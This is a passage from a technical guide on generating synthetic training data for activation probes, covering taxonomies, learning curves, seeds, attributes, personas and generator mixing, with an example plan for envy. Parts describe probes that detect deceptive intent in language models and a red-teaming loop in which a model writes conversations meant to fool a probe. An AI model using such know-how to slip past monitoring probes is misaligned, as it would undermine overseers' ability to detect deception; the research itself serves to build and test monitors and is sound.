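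OpenAI's o3 wrote definitions in this format for hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. Their main fault was inconsistency. For example, "gender" and "gender identity" both included non-binary people, so a tagger could put the same text under either. The two specialists who rated the definitions were co-authors of the paper, and each rated only one concept, so their scores are weak evidence of quality. But any builder can check a list for overlaps like the one between "gender" and "gender identity".

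The researchers also labelled the same texts under two definitions of the same concept, then tried to predict one set of labels from the other. The scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.51, where 0 is no better than guessing from the base rates and 1 is perfect prediction. Two careful definitions can therefore divide a concept quite differently, and the builder partly chooses how many kinds it has.

### Building a taxonomy

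*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin et al., 2026) describes a systematic way to list the kinds of text with a language model. The model first proposes factors that can vary between texts. For envy, these might be the relationship between the people, the advantage envied, and how the envy shows. The model then expands each factor into a tree, one level at a time. Under relationship, "family" might branch into siblings, cousins and in-laws, and "siblings" into rivalry over money, children or a parent's attention.

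To fill in the branches under an entry, the model generates several independent proposals based on the entries above and beside it. A separate call then critiques the result, adding missing branches and merging, editing or removing others. Before the next level, the model can write a short plan to keep all branches similarly detailed.

Davidson and colleagues compared the resulting trees with published taxonomies of harmful online content, logical fallacies and the risks of language models. On average, the trees contained 78% of the experts' entries, compared with 50% when the model wrote a tree without these steps. They also contained many sensible entries that the experts had left out. However, a model from the same family did the judging. The published taxonomies may also have been in the model's training data, so the method could do worse on a concept that nobody has classified before.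 The trees also missed 22% of the experts' entries on average, and the generator would never be asked for examples of those.

The tree also shows how many combinations a given number of examples can cover. Four rivals, four advantages and four ways of showing envy make 64 combinations, so a set of 48 examples can include at most three quarters of them. Davidson and colleagues let the builder weight the combinations and exclude those that make no sense.

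A model can also tag existing texts with the closest entry in the tree, and the builder can then calculate the share of entries that appear at each level. By this measure, real datasets nearly always covered less than the generated ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because the generator's instructions came from the same trees. A kind of text missing from the tree doesn't lower either dataset's score. To find missing kinds, the builder can have a few hundred real texts tagged with "none of these" as an option, then read the texts that receive that tag.

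### Breadth, depth and transfer

The usual advice is to use the budget to cover more kinds of text before adding more examples of each kind. Much of the evidence comes from probes that detect whether a statement is true. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on one dataset, TruthfulQA. It was 82% accurate on that dataset and 54% accurate on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained on 41 datasets from 14 types of task reached about 70% on types of task left out of its training data. Adding types of task generally helped, while 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also reports that detecting misuse across many settings requires both diverse training data and a suitable probe design.

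But 70% is still far too low for a usable detector, and later work found that transfer between tasks is uneven. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes generally fail on new tasks, though they transfer better between some pairs of tasks than others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task reached an AUROC of 0.96 on factual questions, while a probe trained on another arithmetic task transferred only weakly.

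Deception shows a similar pattern. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, took 16 types of deception from a published taxonomy, including bluffs, white lies and forgery. For each type they wrote an honest and a deceptive instruction, and trained a probe to tell which of the two preceded an otherwise identical statement. They then tested the probes on ten deception datasets:

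| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after the test | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper limit, because it comes from picking each winner after seeing the scores. A fairer test used generated examples of each type. In that test, the type's own probe ranked in the top three of the 16 probes for 8 types, compared with 3 types expected by chance. It beat the generic probe for 12 types.

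Changing the instructions explained 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, while changing the facts in the statements explained 2.5%. A list of topics would therefore have missed the variety that mattered here, which was in the type of deceptive intent. Types that look different on a list can also have probes that detect nearly the same thing. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores to the same texts.

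### Learning curves for three concepts

Checkervarty measured how many generated examples a probe needs and examined why the number differs between concepts. It covers three concepts and 14 test sets, with 6,462 conversations in total. Each test set counts as one kind of text.

| Concept | Kinds |
|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | Chatbot conversations; clinical documents; doctor–patient dialogues; software agents calling tools |
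| Harmful reply | An AI making an institutional decision; everyday requests; requests that call for a refusal; personal dilemmas |
| Reply that follows the instruction | Tests for needless refusal; stereotyped answers; answers from an outdated document; contradicting a source; embellishing a text; repeating an earlier answer |

Four generators each wrote 600 examples per concept with each of two prompts. The general prompt contained a definition and one example. The detailed prompt also described every kind of text in the test sets, including what positive and negative examples of each kind look like, and asked for one kind at a time. Checkervarty then trained probes on 10 to 590 of the examples, with eight random draws at each size. The main results are for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Checkervarty repeated the two prompts on three smaller models.

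The table shows AUROC on Gemma, averaged over the four generators. The ceiling is the score of the same type of probe trained on real examples from the test sources.

| Concept | Ceiling | General prompt, 590 examples | Detailed prompt, 80 examples | Detailed prompt, 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Instruction-following | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

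All three concepts can be read from Gemma's activations, so the shortfalls come from the generated data. For instruction-following, 80 examples from a prompt that named the kinds of text worked as well as 590 from one that didn't. For harmful replies, naming the kinds made almost no difference. The gains depend on a very good list, since Checkervarty wrote the descriptions knowing how the test sets were built. They also vary with the generator, and on instruction-following the four detailed sets ended between 0.71 and 0.93.

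To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with a formula for the AUROC after n examples:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (m/n)^c)

L is the starting AUROC, U is the AUROC the curve approaches, and c is the curve's steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples that gives half of the total gain, because setting n = m makes the denominator 2. With L = 0.5, U = 0.9, m = 22 and c = 1, the AUROC is 0.70 after 22 examples, 0.81 after 80 and 0.86 after 198. The half-gain size therefore shows how soon a curve flattens, and a builder should generate several times that number.

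The median half-gain size was 22 for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction-following. The concept and the kind of text explained 42% to 45% of the variation, while the generator, the probed model and the prompt together explained less than 10%. But within instruction-following, the generator mattered about as much as the kind of text.

The individual fits are imprecise, since the 95% interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves. Medians over many curves are more reliable. Instruction-following also needed the most examples on two of the smaller models, and the smallest model, with one billion parameters, could hardly learn it.

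### Why some concepts need more examples

Instruction-following covers six kinds of text and the other concepts cover four, a difference too small to explain a sevenfold gap. Checkervarty tested another explanation, that examples of one kind of instruction-following don't help with the others.

For the test, a language model read and tagged every generated example twice, and its two passes agreed on 90% to 99% of the examples in each set. Checkervarty read 180 of them by hand and agreed with every tag. The model found only one to eight positives for one kind, embellishment, although the prompt had requested it as often as the others. A plain, faithful answer about a text probably fits the kind about answering from a source just as well. Tagging examples by their content reveals gaps like this that copying the requested tag would hide.

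For each kind, Checkervarty trained probes on examples of that kind alone, on the whole set, and on the whole set without that kind. All three were tested on real conversations of the kind. This gives two statistics, and a third needs no separate test set:

- R is the half-gain size of the whole set divided by that of the kind alone. If R is 3, it takes three mixed examples to do the work of one example of the right kind.
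- G is the gain from the set without the kind, as a fraction of the gain from the whole set.
- T, the transfer AUROC, is the score of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the set's other kinds.

Checkervarty repeated the exercise with real examples from the same sources as the test sets. These are the medians:

| Concept | Examples | Half-gain size, own kind | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
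| High-stakes | Generated | 7 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | Generated | 7 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful | Real | 9 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction-following | Generated | 11 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction-following | Real | 17 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

With examples of the right kind, all three concepts are about equally easy to learn, with half-gain sizes of 7 to 17. They differ in how much examples of other kinds help. A probe for high-stakes situations trained without clinical documents still gets nearly all of the gain on them. For instruction-following with real examples, leaving out a kind loses about half the gain on that kind. On generated text, instruction-following needed about ten times as many mixed examples as the other concepts, but only 1.6 times as many examples of the right kind.

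A builder can't tell from the reading vectors which kinds of text can stand in for one another. Checkervarty computed a difference-in-means vector for each kind, and the vectors were about equally close to perpendicular under all three concepts, even though high-stakes kinds could stand in for one another and instruction-following kinds could not. Transfer may also depend on the type of detector. When difference-in-means vectors replaced trained probes, transfer between real kinds was poor for every concept (0.60 to 0.63). Nearly all of the study uses one linear probe design, so anyone who plans to use another detector should measure transfer with that detector.

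### A rule for the budget

Measuring R directly takes several learning curves for each kind of text, plus real conversations to test on. Measuring T takes only one probe per kind and the generated set, so Checkervarty derived a rule for estimating R from T.

Suppose the examples are split equally among K kinds. If the kinds are interchangeable, a probe trained on one works perfectly on the others, so T = 1, and a mixed example is as useful as one of the right kind, so R = 1. If the kinds have nothing in common, T is at chance, 0.5. Only one in K mixed examples then helps with a given kind, so the builder needs K times as many, and R = K.

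The rule joins these two points with a straight line. R falls by K − 1 while T rises by 0.5, so the slope is −2(K − 1), and the line that passes through R = 1 at T = 1 is:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The end points follow from the definitions, but the straight line between them is an assumption.

For instruction-following, K = 6. The generated examples have T = 0.80, which gives R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0, but the measured median over the kinds was 6.3. (The 5.3 in the table is the median over every combination of kind and generator.) The real examples have T = 0.59, which gives R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7.

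Multiplying R by the half-gain size for a single kind gives a budget. With real examples, the budget is 17 × 5.1 ≈ 87, compared with a measured median of 75 for the whole set. With generated examples, it is 11 × 3.0 = 33, but the measured median was 117, so a builder who relied on generated text alone would have budgeted for less than a third of the examples needed.

The estimate is too low because generated kinds look more interchangeable than real ones. T was higher on generated text for all three concepts. Checkervarty also took the probes trained on generated instruction-following examples and tested them on real conversations of the other kinds. Their AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.66, while probes trained on real examples got 0.63 on the same conversations. So the generated examples were about as useful as real ones for this purpose, and the inflated score came from testing on generated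 text. One likely reason is that a single generator wrote every kind in a set, so any pattern that distinguishes its positives from its negatives can recur in all of them.

A generated set therefore makes its gaps look smaller than they are. Testing transfer on even a few dozen real examples of each kind should give a better estimate. Without real examples, it is safer to assume that R is close to K.

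The rule is only a rough guide, even with real text. Its estimate was within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of 14 kinds on real examples and 8 of 13 on generated ones. It also doesn't identify which kinds within a concept need the most examples. R can fall outside the range from 1 to K because examples of other kinds can do harm or help more than examples of the kind itself. For the kind about repeating an earlier answer, the median R on generated examples was 32.

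The rule's result also depends on how finely the builder divides the concept. Six kinds with nothing in common give T = 0.5 and R = 6. If each is split into two identical halves, K becomes 12. Each half transfers perfectly to its match and not at all to the other ten, so the average T is (1 + 10 × 0.5)/11 ≈ 0.545, and the rule gives R = 11. The right answer is still 6, because examples of one half also cover the other. Before counting K, a builder should merge any kinds that transfer to each other almost perfectly.

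Checkervarty expects the ranking of concepts to carry over to other settings better than the exact numbers, but three concepts is a small sample. For a new concept, a builder can use 7 to 17 examples per kind as a starting guess and then check whether the learning curve has flattened.

### What more examples and more generators add

Generating more examples of a kind can't make up for poor ones. When Checkervarty trained probes only on generated examples of the kind being tested, the fitted curves levelled off at a median AUROC of 0.84 for instruction-following, 0.95 for high-stakes and 0.96 for harmful. With real examples, they reached 0.99 to 1.00. The generated curves stop at 80 examples, so these levels are partly extrapolation. Checkervarty also trained probes on up to 540 examples from larger sets, generated with a short prompt for each kind. For three of the six instruction-following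 kinds, those curves also levelled off between 0.78 and 0.85.

The content of the prompt matters more at that point. Claude Opus 5 read real conversations of a given kind and wrote five different prompts for that kind, and the choice of prompt changed the final AUROC by up to 0.23. But Claude had access to the test conversations, so a builder without them should expect less.

Combining generators had a different effect on each concept. Checkervarty pooled 50 general-prompt examples from each of the four generators. For the high-stakes concept, mean AUROC rose from 0.838 with one generator to 0.939 with all four. The pool's fourfold larger size can't fully explain the gain, since 590 general-prompt examples from one generator reached 0.90 at best. For harmful replies, pooling made little difference. For instruction-following, the pool did worse than Llama-3.3-70B's examples alone on four of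 the six kinds.

No generator was best throughout. On instruction-following with the detailed prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's examples gave the best probe at 590 examples (0.93, against 0.88 for Llama's), but at 80 examples Llama's were ahead, 0.80 to 0.72. Llama's examples were the worst for harmful replies. Anyone choosing a generator should compare the options on the concept they want to detect, using the number of examples they plan to train on.

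Checkervarty also tried red-teaming, in which a model writes conversations meant to fool the probe and the builder retrains the probe on those that succeed. When the attackers had descriptions of the kinds of text each concept covers, ten rounds raised AUROC by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes and less than 0.01 for harmful. None of these probes beat the best one trained on prompted examples. Removing the red-teaming examples with the most telltale wording had no measurable effect.

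Test sets need a separate budget. If high-stakes kinds of text can substitute for one another in training, a builder needs fewer training examples, but only a test on each kind can confirm that the probe works there. With 590 examples from the detailed prompt, high-stakes probes scored 0.98 on clinical documents and 0.82 on tool-calling agents, and harmful-reply probes scored 0.97 on personal dilemmas and 0.74 on everyday requests. Some of the labels for the two weak kinds are doubtful, and no one would think to check them without a separate score for each kind. With 50 positives of a kind, a detection rate of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to notice gaps as large as these.

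## Varying the generation prompt with seeds, attributes and personas

If a builder sent the same prompt 80 times to get 80 texts about envy between siblings, many of the replies would describe the same few quarrels in similar words. To get more variety within a kind of text, the builder has to change the prompt from one call to the next. Each prompt can include a different piece of text, called a seed. The builder can also specify attributes such as length, setting and style, or have the generator write as a particular person, called a persona. Other options are to show the generator what it has already written or to switch between generators.

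### Sentence templates as seeds

Abdelwahab and colleagues used seeds to vary the sentence structure of their examples. They split English books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into passages of one to three sentences. GPT-4o then discarded passages that were incoherent, contained stray text such as a chapter number, or weren't mainly about people. This gave them 30,000 templates. They didn't choose the templates for a particular concept, so a builder can reuse them for any concept that involves people.

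GPT-4o wrote the versions with and without the concept from separate prompts. Both prompts included an instruction to keep the order of subjects and verbs but change the meaning. In one template, a man says politely that he had better go. In the version with the concept, democracy, a woman suggests that the online community could decide. In the version without it, she says that a selfie is a bit too much. The prompts named settings from a list of 11, such as politics, music and the workplace.

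Generated texts don't always match the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o relabel every text using the concept's definition, and kept a pair only if its two texts got opposite labels. They refined the relabelling prompt until GPT-4o's labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time. They also removed pairs that contained the concept's name or a close synonym.

| Concept | Examples in the final set | Accuracy of relabelling | Human-labelled texts in the check |
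|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 98% | 360 |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 92% | 500 |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 92% | 600 |
| Envy | 15,350 | 93% | 471 |

Four people labelled the ambition and envy texts for the check, and the researchers dropped the least certain texts. The 98% and 93% figures therefore apply to the clearer cases.

Linear probes trained on these sets did well on held-out examples. For ambition, accuracy at layer 15 and at the last layer was 91% and 92% on Llama-3-8B, 91% and 90% on Gemma-2-2B, and 89% at both layers on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The other concepts gave similar results. The researchers also ran the probes on 50 model-written stories per concept, each with the concept in only two of its 32 sentences. On average, a probe's output on the latest token was above 0.5 in those two sentences and below 0.5 elsewhere.

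The templates didn't remove every clue to the label. A probe on the average of the token vectors from before the model's first layer was 87% accurate for ambition. That average contains no information about word order, so word choice alone is enough to predict most of the labels.

These templates also vary the grammar but leave the situation to the generator. The envy set has 7,675 pairs, so if the 11 contexts are equally common, GPT-4o had to invent about 700 situations for each, and it may well have used some many times. None of the contexts is family life, so envy between siblings could appear only by chance. The prompt for positive examples also required the concept to be "obvious in the context", which discourages subtle examples.

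### Real examples and scenarios as seeds

Seeds can also supply the topic and style. *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of generating tweets to train a sarcasm detector. With a simple prompt, ChatGPT kept returning to a few topics, and its sarcastic tweets often began with "Oh" or "Wow". The researchers then tried what they call grounding, in which they gave the model a real tweet each time and asked for either similar new tweets or sarcastic and sincere rewrites of the original.

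They also tried adding a taxonomy, in which the model lists ways of being sarcastic and then uses one of them. Finally, they tried filtering, which removes generated texts that a classifier can easily distinguish from real ones. The table shows how well detectors trained on each set performed on real tweets. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the sarcastic and sincere classes, and the last column is the share of texts that a classifier labeled as real.

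| Training texts | Macro-F1 | Taken for real |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.48 | 4% |
| Grounding, new tweets | 0.55 | 13% |
| Grounding, rewritten tweets | 0.55 | 15% |
| Grounding and taxonomy | 0.51 | 20% |
| Grounding and filtering | 0.26 | 56% |
| Real tweets with human labels | 0.60 | 95% |

Calling every tweet sincere scores 0.43, so the simple prompt was barely better than no detector. Grounding closed more than half the gap between the simple prompt and real data. Adding the taxonomy made the texts look more real but made the detector worse. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect the detector got worse because they used every type of sarcasm equally often, whereas a few types probably account for most real sarcasm. A builder with a list of types can avoid this by generating more examples of the common ones.

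The filtered texts looked the most real but produced the worst detector. It was right 27% of the time, about the same as calling nearly every tweet sarcastic, so the filter may have upset the balance between the two classes. The 56% figure is also inflated, because the filter and the final score relied on the same criteria. ChatGPT in 2023 was much weaker than current models, but the comparison still shows that how real texts look is a poor measure of how useful they are for training.

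Grounding requires real texts, though they don't need labels. The generated examples also share whatever the real texts have in common, so tweets would be poor seeds for a detector that has to work on long conversations with a chatbot.

Realistic scenarios may not be enough to make long generated conversations diverse. Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, generated maths tutoring sessions from scenarios drawn from the records of real ones. They measured how well the generated sessions covered the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1, using features such as how long the student stays confused and how often the tutor gives hints. Held-out real sessions scored 0.96, while sessions from GPT-5.6-terra scored 0.09 and those from Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.00. The generated conversations developed in far fewer ways than the real ones.

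Coverage rose to 0.57 with GPT-5.6-terra when a small network trained on real sessions planned the sequence of moves and the language model then wrote the words. A move might be a probing question from the tutor or a confused reply from the student. Some of the features describe the plan, and the researchers didn't test whether the written text followed it, so 0.57 may be too high. But the planned sessions were also better training data than the scenario-based ones. A classifier that predicts whether the student's confusion was resolved had a macro-F1 of 0.65 when trained on planned sessions, 0.50 on scenario-based sessions and 0.79 on real ones.

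For a concept like deception in long chats, the seed should specify how the conversation develops, such as whether the lie comes early or late and whether the user becomes suspicious. A one-sentence text about envy has little room for this kind of structure.

### Crossing attributes

Attributes are attractive because a few short lists give a huge number of combinations. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, had ChatGPT suggest attributes and values for several kinds of text, and people chose the best. For news articles, they used 10 subtopics per topic, 6 continents, 5 writing styles and 2 lengths:

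10 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 600 combinations per topic

With 26 topics, there are 15,600 possible combinations for a training set of only 9,000 articles. Each call filled in the prompt with one random combination. Adding three moods would bring the number of combinations to 46,800.

The researchers trained topic classifiers on the results and tested them on real texts:

| Texts | Simple prompt | Random attributes | Real training data |
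|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Product reviews | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% |
| Reddit posts | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% |
| Technical questions | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% |

Adding attributes to the prompt raised accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points and corrected some imbalances. With the simple prompt, about 68% of the news articles were about North America and under 1% were about Africa. Fixing every attribute at the value that had worked best gave significantly lower accuracy than using random values, so variety mattered more than finding good values.

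Adding attributes barely increased the vocabulary, however. The generated news articles contained 20,600 different words with the simple prompt and 21,400 with attributes, compared with 70,800 in the real set. Specifying a writing style such as "op-ed" changes an article's form, but the generator still uses much the same words.

Many attribute combinations are also implausible. One of the generated articles about the "federal budget", with a location in Asia, is about a federal budget proposal in Tokyo, although Japan isn't a federation. For envy, a random draw might produce a prompt for a work email in which someone confesses to resenting a toddler's looks. A model can screen the combinations before generation, but the builder should read the ones it rejects, because some rare combinations do occur.

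Other cells fit the wrong label. For example, ChatGPT suggested the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers as a subtopic of the economy, but it fits international business just as well. Removing such overlaps raised accuracy on product reviews from 61.7% to 66.1%. For concept detection, the positive and negative examples should also have the same settings, formats and lengths, so that a probe can't use these to tell them apart.

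Generating texts for every combination of attributes still doesn't guarantee variety. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, generated software requirements (statements of what a program must do). They crossed 2 levels of detail, 4 sources, 3 formats and 3 industries to get 72 combinations, each with about seven texts per label. When they asked for one text per call, the texts were repetitive and the classifiers trained on them were poor. Asking for 20 per call helped on all four tasks.

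They also had the same model criticise batches of its own texts and revise the prompt several times, to make the texts in a batch as different as possible. These are the F1 scores on real requirements:

| Task | One text per call | Twenty per call | Twenty, prompt revised for diversity | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.325 | 0.763 | 0.718 | 0.685 |
| Quality | 0.430 | 0.590 | 0.609 | 0.688 |
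| Functional | 0.365 | 0.425 | 0.750 | 0.845 |
| Defects | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.448 | 0.372 |

The revised prompt reduced repeated phrases on every task but made two of the four classifiers worse. Diversity alone is therefore a risky target for prompt revision, since a text can differ from the others by being a bad example. (The generated texts beat the real ones on two tasks partly because the real sets were small. There were only 131 real texts about defects, in six unbalanced categories.)

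Attributes work best when they change what happens in the text. Switching from "healthcare" to "telecommunications" may change only a noun in the requirement, as swapping a promotion for a ring did in the forced-smile examples. Varying how envy shows forces a bigger change, because the model can't use the same sentence to describe a barbed compliment and a refusal to attend a wedding.

### What personas change

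*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) presents Persona Hub, the best-known collection of personas, which is derived from web data. The technology site The Decoder describes the two methods used to create it. In the first, a model reads a web text and infers a person who might be associated with it. In the second, a model starts from an existing persona and invents people related to that person. The builder then adds a different persona to each prompt, in the hope that different personas, such as a nurse and a pub landlord, will lead the model to write different things.

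Ge and colleagues collected a billion personas, and *MatrAIx* (2026) has since reached 8.3 billion. A dataset of a few thousand examples can use only a tiny fraction of these, so how much each persona changes the text matters more than how many are available.

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, found that the change was small. They took 100 creative writing prompts and 100 personas from Persona Hub, and had models answer with no persona, a detailed persona, or a short version of it. For example, they cut "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" to "a PR manager". The table shows the compression ratio of the answers, where lower means less repetition. All prompts included a length limit based on the human answer.

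| Model | No persona | Short persona | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 |

Personas made the wording slightly more varied, and adding detail to them made almost no further difference. For Llama, the length limit had a larger effect than a persona. The limit alone lowered the ratio from 2.77 to 2.57, while a detailed persona alone lowered it to 2.71.

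This experiment may understate how much personas can help a dataset builder. Each set of answers already varied because it came from 100 different prompts. Someone who sends one prompt thousands of times starts with much less variety, so personas could add more, though the study didn't test this.

Personas also didn't reduce an embedding-based measure of similarity between answers, which rose slightly for DeepSeek, from 0.54 to 0.55. Answers from a short and a detailed persona to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. This is weak evidence by itself, because Schaeffer and colleagues found values of about 0.7 for answers that shared only the prompt. The similarity was higher for longer prompts (a correlation of 0.36), and Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions override the persona. Prompts for concept datasets are usually detailed, with a definition,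 a kind of text and several attributes, so a persona will probably affect the voice of the examples more than the events in them.

When a persona does affect the events, it may do so through a stereotype. Kambhatla and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which persona prompts flattened or caricatured the groups they described. A generator might have teenage girls envy each other's looks and businessmen envy each other's cars. The texts would appear varied but omit many real kinds of envy. Personas defined by occupation could also shift the examples back towards office settings. The remedy is to choose the advantage independently of the persona, so that some businessmen envy a friend's looks, and to use the same persona in both versions of a pair.

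Newer methods try to make personas less superficial. *DeepPersona* (2025) generates much more detailed profiles than earlier methods. When models answered a personality test as citizens of particular countries, these profiles brought the results 17% closer to real data. *Synthia* (2025) grounds each persona in the posts of a real user of the social network Bluesky. *Persona Generators* (2026) aims to cover the whole range of opinions, including those of hostile and antisocial people, which preference training usually suppresses. That could help with concepts such as envy or deception, because a model trained to be polite may portray envious people too mildly.

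None of these methods solves the problem of matching the proportions found in real text. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that there is still no reliable way to generate personas that match a target population. A set generated with a thousand personas may therefore contain many voices, but in the wrong proportions.

### Memory across batches

Abdelwahab and colleagues told GPT-4o not to repeat ideas from earlier examples, but this instruction works only if the earlier examples are in the prompt. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how often ideas repeat when they are not. They had GPT-5-mini generate five ideas per call in 200 calls. They counted an idea from the last 50 calls as a near-copy if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with that of any idea from the first 50. Near-copies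 made up 34% of the exam questions, 8.4% of the creative writing prompts and 4% of the packaging ideas from the last 50 calls.

Their method adds a memory that affects both the filter and the prompt. The filter rejects any new idea that nearly copies an accepted one. Before each call, the method adds the ten latest ideas, five ideas from the most crowded areas and a count of ideas per category to the prompt. The prompt alternates between four strategies, such as filling the emptiest categories or reversing an assumption behind recent ideas. As in verbalized sampling, the model estimates how likely another model would be to have each idea, and the method discards ideas with an estimate of 10% or more.

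The share of late near-copies fell to 0% in all three domains, almost by definition, because the filter removes exactly what the measure counts. The share of ideas the filter rejected is more informative. When the changing prompt told the model what to avoid, this share fell from 15.5% to 8.1% for exam questions and from 30.1% to 11.0% for packaging ideas from Claude Haiku 4.5, so the model itself produced fewer repeats.

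The evidence that memory broadens the range of ideas is weaker. A clustering program found 17 or 18 groups of packaging ideas in each of three runs of the full method. It found 9 groups in one run with the filter alone, and 2, 14 and 17 in three runs with no memory. But these counts depend heavily on the program's settings. With a smaller minimum group size, the runs without memory had more groups than the full method.

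A strict filter can also remove too much. The threshold of 0.85 left only 54 exam questions to train a classifier on, and its F1 score was 12.7%. A threshold of 0.90 left 164, and the score was 44.9%. In a set of matched pairs, the filter might reject the envious text because it closely resembles its negative version. To avoid this, the builder can store one-line descriptions of situations in the memory instead of finished texts.

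A builder with a fixed list of kinds also has an advantage over Lingo and Chhajer's method, where the model names its own categories. In the packaging run, the model produced 707 different category labels, far too many to show which areas need more ideas.

### Several generators

A second generator tends to produce different text from the first, though the two still overlap a good deal. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared using more models with giving one model better instructions. The study used 35 models from nine providers to generate comments for about 7,500 YouTube videos, with up to about 15 models per video. The human comparison comments date from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots could have written them.

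Some prompts described only the video, while others also assigned an aspect, such as a technical comparison or a joke that fans of a game would know. The researchers took the aspects from clusters of the human comments. In meaning and wording, the sets ranked in this order, from most to least varied:

1. Human comments
2. Several models with aspects, and one model with aspects (about equal)
3. Several models without aspects
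4. One model with varied sampling settings
5. One model with a plain prompt

A single model prompted with aspects produced more varied content than several models prompted without them. In variety of tone, which includes sentiment, humour and sarcasm, several models without aspects came second to humans. But their mix of tones matched the human mix less closely than when the prompts included aspects.

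Each added model helped less than the one before. Models from the same provider wrote more similar comments than models from different providers, so three models from three companies are better than three versions of one model. Generated sets also lost variety faster than human-written sets as they grew, so a sample of 20 texts can make a generator look more varied than it is.

The extra variety hardly affected a classifier trained to recognise emotions in comments. Its macro-F1 on human comments was 0.63 with one model and a plain prompt, 0.62 with several models and the same prompt, and 0.64 with aspects, whether one model or several wrote the examples. Training on human data also gave 0.64. This agrees with Checkervarty's mixed results from pooling generators for probes. A second and third generator are easy to try, but the builder should write the list of kinds first.

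If more than one model generates the examples, each must write both positive and negative ones. If one model wrote the envious texts and another wrote the rest, a probe could separate them by the models' styles.

### A prompt plan for envy

The following plan illustrates how a builder might combine these techniques for a set of about 1,000 short texts. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It uses the definition of envy from Abdelwahab and colleagues, which requires resentment or discontent.

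| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Sibling, friend, colleague, neighbour, former classmate, stranger online | 6 |
| Advantage | Money, looks, talent, status, someone's affection | 5 |
| How the envy shows | Barbed compliment, complaint, avoidance, prying questions, confession | 5 |
| Format | Text message, diary entry, forum post, email, dialogue, message to a chatbot | 6 |
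| Length | One or two sentences, or a paragraph | 2 |

These make 6 × 5 × 5 × 6 × 2 = 1,800 cells, three times as many as the plan will use. The relationship and the advantage determine most of what happens, so the builder covers all 30 combinations of those two and draws the other values at random.

The first step is to collect situations. For each of the 30 combinations, three generators from different companies take turns listing ten situations, which takes 90 calls and gives 900 situations. Each prompt includes those already accepted for that combination:

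> List ten different situations in which someone could envy a brother or sister because of a parent's affection. Write one line for each. Vary the people's ages, the place and the event that sets off the envy. Do not reuse any of these situations: [accepted situations].

The builder removes near-copies and implausible situations, then keeps 20 per combination, or 600 in all. Checking 900 single lines by eye takes an hour or two and is much easier than finding repeated situations in finished texts.

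In the second step, each generator turns 200 of the situations into pairs of texts. The builder draws a format, a length and a way of showing envy for each pair, and adds a real message in the same format as a seed for style, with any personal details removed:

> A man in his fifties learns that his mother has asked his sister, not him, to come with her to the hospital. Write two text messages he might send his sister, each one or two sentences long. In the first, he envies her, and it shows in a barbed compliment. In the second, he does not envy her and is worried about their mother. Match the style of this message, but not its content: [real message]. Do not use the words "envy" or "jealous".

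The mood of the second text also varies at random among pleased, worried and annoyed about something else, because otherwise the texts without envy might all be cheerful. The plan leaves out personas because the situation already specifies who is writing and the real message supplies a voice.

Before making all 600 calls, the builder generates one pair for each of the 30 combinations and reads all 60 texts. This should reveal most problems with the prompt, such as second messages that still sound resentful.

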